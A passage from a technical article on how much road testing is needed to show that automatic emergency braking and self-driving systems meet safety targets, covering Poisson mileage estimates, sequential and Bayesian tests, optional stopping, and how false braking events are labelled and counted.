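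Estimating the death rate itself takes much longer. The random variation in a Poisson count is roughly the square root of the count, so a count of 100 deaths would typically vary by about 10, or 10%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

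They also calculated how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is safer than human drivers. If its death rate is really 20% below the human one, it needs about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving this at 95% confidence, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet with a death rate only 5% lower would need 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

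A small improvement is hard to tell from chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths at the 2013 rate, and a fleet that is 20% better would cause about 99 on average. The fleet's death count would typically vary by about 10 by chance. The gap of 25 deaths is therefore only two and a half times the usual variation, even over a distance that no test fleet could drive.

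The same formulas work for unintended braking. The last column below applies them to one event per million miles, and the other columns give Kalra and Paddock's results.

| What the test has to show | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | Reported injuries, 77 per 100 million | Reported crashes, 190 per 100 million | Unintended braking, 100 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 3.0 million |
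| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million | 96 million |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million | 124 million |

*Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. For deaths, this is hard to dispute. By the same arithmetic, ten cars could complete the event-free test for unintended braking in a few years, because the target rate allows these events more often than deaths occur. Measuring the rate to within 20%, however, would take the same ten cars about 110 years.

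Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic. They treat the human death rate as exact and permanent, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.26 in 2023. The newer rate reduces the event-free distance from 275 million miles to about 238 million, because a higher human death rate is easier to beat. However, they also mention that showing a vehicle to be at most slightly worse than a human driver might take fewer miles than showing it to be better.

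The hundred-car fleet they assumed was larger than any they knew of in 2016, but commercial fleets such as Waymo's have since grown far beyond that. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) still cites the statistical argument that road testing alone cannot demonstrate reliability, alongside newer Bayesian methods that combine test results with earlier evidence.

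### Why one million miles are too few

Showing that a system meets a target of one event per million miles takes a test longer than one million miles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove that a million-mile test cannot reliably tell a system that has accidents at this rate from one that never does. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and used the result to argue for their own mathematical safety model.

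Their lemma concerns an event with a probability p below 0.1 in each sample, such as an hour of driving. After 1/p independent samples, the chance of having seen no event is at least e⁻², or about 14%. This chance is 1 − p raised to the power 1/p. For p below 0.1, 1 − p is at least e⁻²ᵖ, and raising e⁻²ᵖ to the power 1/p gives e⁻².

For rare events this lower bound is quite loose. The actual chance is close to 37%, the value the Poisson model gives for a million miles at one event per million miles.

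When no accident happens, the flawed system and the perfect one have the same accident record. Any fixed procedure based only on whether accidents happened must then give the same result for both, however sophisticated its statistics. This argument doesn't apply to a procedure that also uses near misses or the software's internal predictions, which may differ between the two systems even when neither has an accident.

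Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the fatal accident rate for human drivers at one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. They say a system would have to drive 30 million miles to show that it matches this rate. They expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower, which would take 30 billion miles to show, and they add that changing a single line of planning code would mean driving those miles again.

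Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is about nine times the 30 million because they use a lower human death rate and a higher confidence level. Their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one per 92 million miles, about three times the distance that the Mobileye team assumed. A test as long as the average distance between events provides only 63% confidence, and 95% requires three times as much driving. Multiplying 30 million by three twice gives about 270 million miles.

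By their own lemma, 30 million miles are therefore not enough. A fleet with the fatal accident rate they assume for human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. The same correction raises their 30 billion miles to about 90 billion at 95% confidence.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Aviation engineers met this problem earlier because their targets are much stricter. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. A single unit would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 units, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. One failure would be too few for a reliable estimate, and fault-tolerant systems cost so much that a test rarely includes more than ten.

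They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment that they analysed, removing bugs from a program lowered its probability of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1% after six measurements. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target. But the last bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. The trend could help predict when the software would be good enough, but it would not shorten the testing needed to confirm the prediction.

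The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, two of them should fail together only about once in 33 million hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 100,000 hours because the teams made similar mistakes. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system to be over 300 times more reliable than it is. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, joint failures were much more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Engineers could make the same mistake with an AEB system that brakes only when radar and camera agree. If one road scene can cause a false detection in both, treating their errors as independent would underestimate how often the system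 brakes without cause.

Butler and Finelli conclude that showing a failure rate of one in 100 million hours takes more than 100 million hours of testing, which at 30 mph would be more than 3 billion miles. The target for unintended braking is far less extreme. One event per million miles is about one in 33,000 hours at that speed. This falls within what they call "moderate reliability", from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in 10 million, where they think experiments can still give an answer. A manufacturer can show directly that its system meets the target if it drives 100,000 test hours with no unintended braking.

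## What to do when an event occurs, and what earlier knowledge may count

Suppose a fleet of ten test cars has driven 2 million of its planned 3 million miles, over more than two years, when one car brakes without cause. The system has failed under the rule the manufacturer chose beforehand, and the test is over.

The failure is fairly weak evidence against the system. A system exactly at the target has an 86% chance of at least one unintended braking in 2 million miles, but a system ten times better has an 18% chance. A manufacturer that believes in its system will therefore want to keep driving.

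### Extending the test

Switching to a longer test only after an event occurs gives a bad system two ways to pass. For example, a manufacturer might drive another 2.74 million miles to reach the 4.74 million required by a test that allows one event, hoping for no more events.

A system exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing the original test. It also has a 15% chance of braking without cause exactly once in the first 3 million miles, and then a 17% chance of covering the remaining 1.74 million without a second event. This adds 2.6 percentage points, raising the risk of passing such a system to 7.6%. A further extension to 6.3 million miles, with two events allowed, raises it to 9.4%. With no limit on extensions, a system exactly at the target would eventually pass.

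This practice is called optional stopping. Betschinske and colleagues rule it out for the fixed-distance test and require a new test instead, with a modified system if necessary.

### Repairing and retrying

Starting again from zero has the same weakness if the manufacturer can do it repeatedly. Suppose the rate of unintended braking is exactly at the target and the repairs don't change it. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 14 attempts, it exceeds one half. Failed attempts are also fairly short, because each ends at its first event, after about 840,000 miles on average.

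A real repair usually lowers the failure rate, but it's hard to know by how much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs tend to improve reliability less. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how bad that fault may be.

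### A test that allows for continual checking

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the tester look at the results at any time. It compares two possible rates, here the target rate R₀ and a better rate R₁. After D miles and k events, the record is

**(R₁ ÷ R₀)ᵏ × e^((R₀ − R₁)D)**

times as likely if the true rate is R₁ as it is if the true rate is R₀. Event-free miles raise this ratio and each event lowers it. The system passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α and fails when it drops to β ÷ (1 − α). Here α is the accepted risk of passing a system at the target, and β is the accepted risk of failing a system at the better rate. Solving for the distance at which the system passes gives

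**D = [ln((1 − β) ÷ α) + k × ln(R₀ ÷ R₁)] ÷ (R₀ − R₁)**

With a target of one unintended braking per million miles, a better rate of one per 10 million, and 5% for both risks, the system passes after about 3.3 million miles if no event occurs, and each event adds about 2.6 million. These distances are the first logarithm (2.94) and the second (2.30), each divided by the difference between the rates (0.9 per million miles).

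| Unintended brakings so far | Passes when the total distance reaches | Fails if the latest event came before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 million miles | – |
| 1 | 5.8 million | – |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 1.8 million miles |
| 3 | 10.9 million | 4.4 million |

After the event at 2 million miles, the fleet could continue and pass at 5.8 million. Allowing this adds 0.3 million miles to the test when no event occurs. A system ten times better than the target then passes about 95% of the time, compared with 74% in the fixed-distance test, and drives about 4 million miles on average. A system only twice as good as the target still passes just over a third of the time.

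These risks hold only if the tester chooses the two rates properly. Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri (2024) proposed using Wald's test to plan the test mileage of driver-assistance systems. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this test compares the acceptable rate with a worse one derived from a confidence interval. It therefore decides whether a system is more likely to be barely acceptable or clearly bad. It needs fewer miles, but it does not reliably reject systems that are slightly worse than acceptable.

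Suppose the acceptable rate is one event per million miles and the worse rate is one per 300,000. With both risks at 5%, a system passes after only 1.3 million event-free miles. A system that brakes without cause once per 900,000 miles, and so misses the target, would pass more than 90% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues require both rates to be at least as strict as the acceptable one, and the rates in the table meet this requirement.

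They also examine whether a correctly designed sequential test could be shorter than the fixed-distance test. They calculate that, with α at 1%, the distance needed to pass with one event on record is shorter than the fixed test's event-free distance only if β exceeds about 92%, so the test would fail nearly every good system.

That bound assumes that the tester evaluates the results only when an event occurs. A system can also pass before its first event, and then the condition is much weaker. With k = 0, Wald's distance is ln((1 − β) ÷ α) ÷ (R₀ − R₁), and the fixed distance is −ln(α) ÷ R₀. The sequential test is shorter whenever

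**β > 1 − α^(R₁ ÷ R₀)**

In the example, a system at the better rate has a 74% chance, α^(R₁ ÷ R₀), of passing the fixed-distance test. The sequential test therefore saves miles on an event-free run only if β exceeds 26%, which makes it less likely than the fixed test to pass that system. Its main advantage is that an event doesn't end the test, as Betschinske and colleagues also conclude.

### Starting from a prior

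Both tests so far limit how often bad systems pass. Bayesian inference instead gives a probability that this particular system is good, which requires a starting belief.

The prior assigns a probability to each possible rate before the test. The update multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed result, then rescales the products to add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior. In the earlier group of 100 systems, ten were good, so the prior probability of a good one was 10%. After a pass, the posterior probability was about 70%.

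The rate can take any value, so the prior is a curve. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a ÷ b. After k events in D miles, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + D, so the prior has much the same effect as a record of earlier driving.

A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0). After D event-free miles, the posterior probability that the rate is below R is 1 − e⁻ᴿᴰ, which reaches 95% at 3.0 million miles. With one event, the probability reaches 95% at 4.74 million miles. The fixed-distance tests require the same distances, although their 95% is a confidence level rather than the probability that the rate is below R.

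Another standard choice, Jeffreys' prior (a = 0.5, b = 0), gives more weight to rates near zero. With it, the posterior probability reaches 95% after only 1.9 million event-free miles. With the same driving record, the system in the example would have passed about 80,000 miles before the car braked without cause. But a system exactly at the target has a 15% chance of driving 1.9 million miles without an event.

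For a safety decision, the flat prior seems a better default than Jeffreys' prior, because it keeps the risk of passing a system at the target at 5% in a test of fixed length. Betschinske and colleagues also recommend the flat prior, but they argue that someone who knows nothing about the rate has no reason to favour low values. However, a prior that is flat over rates is not flat over the distances between events, whereas Jeffreys' prior does not depend on which scale is used. A flat prior over rates from zero to one per mile is also not neutral about the target. Before any testing, it gives a system only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the target.

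A posterior also allows predictions. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system with D event-free miles will go another t miles without an event. For a known rate, the Poisson model gives this chance directly. Averaged over the posterior from a flat prior, it becomes

**D ÷ (D + t)**

When t equals D, the result is one half, so a system that has driven 3 million miles without an unintended braking has an even chance of driving another 3 million without one. Under Jeffreys' prior the chance would be 71%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that testing alone adds little when the required failure-free period is much longer than the test. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will achieve them.

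Statisticians disagree about whether optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians. The posterior depends only on the miles and the events, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. But someone who starts with a flat prior and stops as soon as the posterior probability that the system meets the target reaches 95% is following the extension rule described above. Under that rule, a system exactly at the target would pass 7.6% of the time with one extension, and more often with further ones.

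### How much to drive after a repair

The formula for the event-free distance in ISO 21448 goes back to Littlewood and Wright's 1997 paper, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. They considered the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor, which had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this at 99% confidence required about 4,600 demands without a failure.

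If the software failed during the test, the proposal was to repair it and repeat the same test. This looks cautious because it ignores the earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. Littlewood and Wright used a flat prior and counted both. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software would need another 5,635 demands without failure, about 1,000 more than in the original test. If it came on the last demand, the software would need only another 2,033.

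For a target of one unintended braking per million miles, at 95% confidence, a test with one event requires 4.74 million miles in total, whenever the event occurs. If the event comes after 100,000 miles, the repaired system has to drive 4.64 million more. If it comes after 2 million, the system has to drive only 2.74 million more. If it comes after about 1.75 million miles, the second test is shorter than the first was planned to be.

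Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about a failure that makes the next test easier. They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, for example a 95% chance of no unintended braking in the next 158,000 miles. I.e., with t as that distance, the condition is

**[D ÷ (D + t)]ᵏ⁺¹ ≥ 0.95**

This also takes 3.0 million miles without an event, but 6.1 million with one. After the event at 2 million miles, the repaired system would have to drive another 4.1 million. Even if the event came on the last mile of the first test, the second test would be slightly longer than the first. The prediction is stricter because, unlike a limit on the rate, it depends on how bad the system could be in the remaining 5% of cases.

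The prediction rule also protects better against repeated attempts. If the repairs change nothing, a system exactly at the target passes less than 6% of the time, however many events the manufacturer will accept before giving up.

Both rules assume that a repair leaves the rate unchanged. The assumed rate is therefore too high after a good repair and too low after a harmful one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make the software much worse, but they do not model this.

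The tester must also decide whether to drive the extra miles at all. Morton and colleagues calculate testing schedules that weigh the reward for showing that a system is safe against the harm from each event. After K events in N miles, another n miles can be expected to produce roughly nK ÷ N events. If the reward is worth five events and the record shows one event in 2 million miles, it makes no sense to plan more than 10 million further miles as a single step, because that distance would already produce about five events.

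### Assuming the least favourable prior

Few engineers could defend a whole curve of prior probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few statements about that curve. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to road tests. The assessor states how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the target. They also state a rate so low that no vehicle could beat it, for instance because tyres sometimes burst. The method then uses the prior that fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

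If the test has no events, this worst prior contains only two rates. The system either just meets the goal, with the stated confidence θ, or just misses the target. The event-free distance is then

**D = ln[(C ÷ (1 − C)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (R − G)**

where C is the required confidence, R the target rate and G the goal.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, for which the fixed-distance test takes 275 million miles. They set the goal at one-hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The table applies the same assumptions to the target for unintended braking, so its goal is one event per 100 million miles.

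| Confidence in the goal before the test | Event-free miles for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The reduction in test mileage comes entirely from the prior confidence, and an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems, and how often similarly verified systems later proved sound. For AEB, justifying 90% confidence in a rate 100 times better than the target would take very strong evidence.

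An event sharply changes the mileage required. If the floor is one unintended braking per billion miles, the assessor who was 90% confident now needs 7.7 million miles in total, compared with 4.7 million under a flat prior. In the worst case, an event would be extremely unlikely if the system were good, so the event is strong evidence that the system is bad. Each tenfold reduction in the floor adds 2.3 million miles, and with no floor, no distance would be enough.

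The 2026 analysis by Salako and Muhammad extends this to software that can fail in two ways, by a false alarm or by a missed danger. In their example, a safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records only that it failed, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore the lost confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, and the assessor sets a floor for each type, it needs about 10 trillion. If the assessor sets a floor only for both types together, no number of correct decisions can restore that confidence, because a good system might never produce that type of failure.

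The less detailed log therefore gives the more optimistic answer, even with a method designed to be cautious. This is a reason to record unintended AEB brakings and missed obstacles separately. Salako and Muhammad also find that doubts about whether failures are independent can weaken the evidence from long event-free runs. In the worst case, confidence first rises with the number of successes and then falls towards zero, because unchanging conditions can produce long periods without failures even in a bad system.

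### Credit for an earlier vehicle

A manufacturer's strongest prior evidence often comes from the previous model. ISO 21448 allows "expert knowledge with similar systems" to reduce the driving requirement, but gives no method for calculating the reduction. If the previous model drove 2 million miles without an unintended braking, then under a flat prior the new model still has to drive 1.0 million miles if the earlier miles count in full, or 2.0 million if they count half. The test data don't determine how much the earlier miles should count, and Betschinske and colleagues advise against using such knowledge until there is an accepted method.

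Littlewood and Strigini raise the same difficulty, since there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even a company's good record with whole products supports only modest confidence in its next one. If its last n systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For five systems this is 86%, assuming the sixth is comparable to the others.

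Zhao and colleagues offer a way to give a new version partial credit for the old version's miles. The assessor states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again assumes the least favourable prior. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% probability it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. Scaled to the target for unintended braking, the old version's record is 0.75 million miles, and the new version needs about 0.2 million more at 99% probability or 1.9 million more at 80%.

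At 80%, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did, because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met the goal, and the new one has only a weaker link to that goal. More event-free miles on the old version don't always help, because an extremely good record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptional, and therefore that the new one is worse.

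*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter. It counts road tests only for the software version that did the driving, and it requires some for every version. This rule is safer when a manufacturer can't say how a change affects braking. Partial credit for tests of earlier versions is reasonable if the manufacturer has records of how often its past updates made braking worse and sets the amount of credit before the new test begins.

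A manufacturer that repairs its system after the event at 2 million miles can count those miles towards the next test only if it also counts the event. If it counts both in full, with a flat prior, the repaired system still has 2.74 million miles to drive.

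## Deciding which braking events were false

The test ended at 2 million miles because someone judged one braking event to be unnecessary. If that person had judged it justified, the ten cars would have kept driving and might have passed about a year later. In a test that allows no false braking events, one judgement can decide the outcome of more than three years of driving.

### Three meanings of "required"

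Betschinske and Peters found three meanings of "required" braking in the literature: the driver would want it, the situation was dangerous by some measure, or a collision would have happened without it.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist and plans to steer around them with half a metre to spare. Just before the driver starts to steer, AEB predicts a collision and brakes.

If the test is what the driver wanted, the braking was false, because this driver had seen the cyclist. A driver who was looking at a phone would probably have welcomed it. If the test is danger, the braking was justified when any gap under a metre counts as dangerous, but false when the limit is 30 centimetres. If the test is the outcome, the braking was false, because the car would have missed the cyclist without braking.

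A simulator can run the same scene again without the braking, so it is easy to check whether a collision would have followed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts braking as false if the simulated crossing would have ended without a collision. The system braked in 799 of 71,497 such crossings, or 1.1%. On the road each scene happens only once, so somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the braking.

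Judging by outcome is also strict, because AEB has to act before the outcome is certain. If a system braked only when a collision was 90% likely, and its estimates were always right, one in ten of its interventions would still count as false. Still, this is probably the best of the three definitions for a mileage test, because it counts braking in a near miss against the system and leaves the manufacturer less room to argue that a particular event was dangerous enough. The manufacturer has to choose a definition before the test begins.

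### Comparing a prediction with what followed

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a New Approach for Reducing the Safety Validation Effort of Driving*, proposed judging an intervention by whether the prediction behind it came true. This is difficult because a driver who brakes in time prevents the collision, even though the prediction was right.

Betschinske and Peters turned the idea into a rule that removes the driver's braking from the record. An imaginary car follows the real car's path but keeps the acceleration the real car had when the system made its prediction. The other road user moves exactly as recorded. If the two outlines touch within the five seconds the prediction covers, the prediction was true; otherwise, it was false. In the cyclist example, the imaginary car follows the driver's path around the bicycle without touching it, so the braking counts as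 false.

They tested the rule on their simplified AEB by replaying drone recordings of traffic on motorways and at motorway exits, roundabouts, intersections and a university campus. The AEB would have braked 358 times. They dropped 108 of these events because one of the road users left the recording before the predicted collision, and 46 more because of possible errors in the data or its annotation. Of the remaining 204, the rule classified 36 as true and 168 as false.

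These counts do not measure the error rate of commercial systems. The simplified software took the positions of other road users from the recordings instead of detecting them by radar or camera, so the experiment hardly tested the rule on false detections such as those from steel plates. The counts also depended on the mix of roads. Before the 46 exclusions, 169 of the events came from 602 km of driving at intersections, or one every 3.6 km, while on motorways the software did not brake once in almost 36,000 km.

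Three people with a background in automotive engineering then judged the same events from an overhead replay. They answered four questions on a five-point scale: whether they would want the braking, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have happened, and whether the braking was correct overall. Betschinske and Peters measured the three raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was between 0.64 and 0.71 on the four questions, around the 0.67 that researchers usually consider acceptable. On the overall question, all three gave the same answer for 73% of the events.

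Even before the labellers saw the rule's decisions, their overall answers were on average closer to the rule's than to one another's. For 15 of the 168 events that the rule classified as false, at least one labeller did not agree after seeing its decision. All 15 were close passes, like the one in the cyclist example.

The 21 disputed classifications among the 36 events classed as true are more worrying. In 18 of them, accelerating slightly less or braking slightly harder, by much less than 1 metre per second squared, would have prevented the collision. Most drivers would make such a small correction without thinking about it. The rule is meant to err only by classing justified braking as false, but here it may have classed false braking as justified. The number of false events would rise from 168 to 189 if the doubting labellers were right about all 21, and fall to 153 if they were right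 only about the 15 close passes.

The rule also assumes that the driver would not have swerved and that the other road user would not have reacted. The labellers were limited too, because they had no view from the driver's seat. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to check human labellers, but not yet to replace them. Its clear advantage is that it is applied to the object that caused the braking, whereas a person watching a busy junction might approve of braking for a nonexistent object because something else looked dangerous.

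### Judging by the driver's reaction

Gong and Wang used the driver's behaviour as evidence in their study of 20 Volvo buses in London. The buses recorded when automatic emergency braking (AEB) would have braked, but the system did not intervene. In 3,160 recordings made between December 2023 and May 2026, the researchers found 123 events above 10 km/h that met their criteria for emergency braking.

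An event counted as false if the time to collision exceeded a limit, which was 1.4 seconds at low speed and about 1.9 seconds at 40 km/h, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. By this definition, 63 events were false and 60 were justified. Of the false events, 21 met only the first condition, 21 met only the second, and 21 met both.

Many of the events classified as justified are doubtful. In 60 of the 123 events the radar showed no target ahead, so Gong and Wang couldn't calculate a time to collision and relied on the driver's reaction alone. They classified 43 of these 60 as justified because the driver was braking, but a bus driver also brakes for stops and red lights. If all 43 were really false, the number of false events would rise from 63 to 106, or 86% of the total. If time to collision were the only criterion, it would fall to 42, or 34%. The true number could be anywhere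 in that range, since a missing radar target doesn't prove that the road was empty.

Judging an event by the driver's reaction can also mislabel justified braking as false. In three events there was a target and the time to collision was short, but the events counted as false because the driver didn't brake. An inattentive driver, whom AEB is meant to help, would produce the same record. Video could settle such cases, but only one of the 123 events had any, and it confirmed that the intervention was justified. Gong and Wang therefore treat their labels as candidates for expert review.

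### Events that the driver hides

A driver who brakes early can also prevent a false activation. For example, a guard rail at the entrance to a curve can set off AEB before the driver steers. If the driver keeps up speed until the bend, the time to collision with the rail falls below the threshold and AEB brakes. If the driver slows down first, the time to collision may never fall that far, and the record shows no event. The prediction-comparison rule can't account for the prevented activation, because it classifies only braking that the system triggered.

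Pressing the accelerator can also hide events. According to a United Nations working group report on the vehicle regulations website GlobalAutoRegs, a car industry representative pointed out that drivers can suppress unwanted AEB braking this way. In the London data, drivers were pressing the accelerator within 1.2 seconds in 23 of the 63 false events. In a vehicle that lets the accelerator override AEB, some of those events might have been too short for anyone to notice.

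Test drivers can prevent false braking by slowing down early for bends. The measured rate is still right for customers who slow down as early. But professional test drivers who know the braking system is under evaluation probably watch the road more closely than customers do, in which case customers would experience false braking that the test never recorded.

### Counting without reviewing everything

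A fleet can produce more possible events than people have time to examine. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, estimates the rate of unwanted behaviour from partly reviewed records. Software first flags candidate events, with settings that accept many wrong candidates to avoid missing real ones. Reviewers discard the obvious mistakes and pass the rest to more expert colleagues, who make the final decision.

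If the reviewers at each stage choose their candidates at random, Waymo can scale up the number of confirmed events to estimate the total. Suppose the software flags 1,000 candidates. Junior reviewers examine 500 of them and pass on 40, and experts examine 20 of the 40 and confirm 2. Reviewers at each stage examined half of their candidates, so Waymo doubles the confirmed count twice, which gives an estimate of 8 events. The estimate is unbiased, but with only two confirmed events it is very uncertain.

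Two standard ways of calculating the uncertainty in an event rate fail when events are rare. If reviewers confirm no events, both methods give a range from zero to zero, even though the true rate may be higher. In Waymo's simulations of rare events, with a tenth of the candidates reviewed at the first stage, ranges meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time contained it as little as 60% of the time. Waymo recommends a method based on the gamma distribution, whose ranges contained the true rate about 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide.

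When reviewers confirm no events, the gamma method agrees with the rule of three. If they examine every candidate from 3 million miles and confirm none, the upper 95% limit is one event per million miles. If they examine a random half of the candidates and confirm none, the limit is one per 500,000 miles. If they confirm one event in that half, the limit is about one per 316,000 miles.

These limits assume that the software flags every real event and that the reviewers never make a mistake. Waymo's statisticians make both assumptions for simplicity, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how many events the software misses, because somebody would have to find a few missed events in a huge amount of ordinary driving. This is less of a problem in an AEB test, since the car can log every activation. The remaining risk is that a reviewer mistakes a false activation for a justified one.

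### What missed events do to the mileage

If reviewers recognise only half of the false events, 3 million event-free miles support an upper limit of one false event per 500,000 miles rather than one per million. Under the Poisson model, if reviewers recognise a share s of false events, a system with a true rate R produces recognised events at a rate of R × s. The test limits R × s to one per million miles, so the limit on R is 1/s times as high. This assumes that reviewers miss each event independently of the others.

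| Share of false events recognised | Rate that 3 million event-free miles support | Event-free miles needed for one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | one per 1,000,000 miles | 3.0 million |
| 90% | one per 900,000 | 3.3 million |
| 80% | one per 800,000 | 3.7 million |
| 50% | one per 500,000 | 6.0 million |
| 25% | one per 250,000 | 12.0 million |

If half of the false braking events go unrecognised, a system exactly at the target passes the 3-million-mile test 22% of the time instead of 5%. To restore the original confidence, ten cars would have to drive for almost seven years instead of about three and a half.

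Missing half of the events is plausible. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100,000 AEB activations labelled by people at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. For every 50 activations they labelled justified, they labelled one false and one late. About 1% of those labelled justified were really false or late. In 5,200 activations, the labellers would have correctly identified 200 as false or late and missed another 50 among the 5,000 they labelled justified. They had therefore missed about a fifth of the false or late activations, although 99% of their "justified" labels were correct.

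Li Auto then introduced software to pick out suspicious activations for people to check, and the number of false and late activations found rose by 80%. If the true number stayed the same, the earlier process found at most 56% of them. When Hao and colleagues set the software to catch 90% of false activations, about 40% of the activations it flagged as false were not.

A tester who knows what share of false braking events reviewers recognise can correct for the ones they miss. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating the rate of rare failures, divides the rate of correctly flagged failures by the share of failures that the detector catches. This works only if the share is the same in the test as in the sample used to measure it. If reviewers recognise no false events in the test, the tester has to divide the upper limit on the rate of recognised events by the share, because dividing a count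 of zero still gives zero.

Measuring the share of false braking events that reviewers recognise requires events already known to be false, which are scarce. Suppose a manufacturer mixes 20 of these into the events under review and the reviewers recognise 16. The best estimate of the share is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true share could be as low as 60%. A cautious manufacturer would use the lower figure and drive 5 million miles instead of 3.7 million.

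Reviewers can also mistake a justified activation for a false one. If a test includes 100 justified activations and each has a 1% chance of being called false, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be. That would end a test that allows no false events, even if the system never brakes without cause. A second review helps if it covers every activation. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report that experts at Li Auto reviewed and independently double-checked every activation in a new system's first 10 million km, when it did not brake the cars. They found more than 100 justified activations for every false one. That ratio also improves when more dangerous traffic makes justified activations more common, so it does not give the rate of false activations per mile.

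Checking every activation twice is expensive, so a manufacturer might be tempted to recheck only those that the first reviewer called false. The second review could then remove events from the count of false activations but could not add any that the first reviewer missed.

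## Whether past miles represent the driving to come

Suppose reviewers classify every activation correctly, and the ten test cars finish 3 million miles with no unintended braking. At 95% confidence, the system brakes without cause less than once per million miles, but only in driving conditions like those of the test. Customers will drive on other roads, in other cars, and probably with later software.

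### Easy roads and hard roads

Suppose a system brakes without cause 0.1 times per million miles on 95% of customers' miles, which are mostly on motorways and open country roads. On the other 5%, in narrow streets with parked cars and low bridges, it does so 20 times per million. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 per million miles, so the system narrowly misses the target.

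If the test fleet drives the same mix of roads as the customers, this system passes the 3-million-mile test about 4% of the time. If the fleet drives only the easy roads, the expected number of events is 0.3, and the system passes 74% of the time.

| Share of test miles on hard roads | Expected unintended brakings in 3 million miles | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 41% |
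| 2.5% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 5% (same as customers) | 3.3 | 4% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 0.2% |

About 91% of the unintended brakings happen on the hard roads, so a small error in those roads' share of the miles has a large effect. This system would pass more than four times as often with a fleet that drove 2.5% of its miles on hard roads as with a fleet that had the right mix, even though the first fleet might look representative enough.

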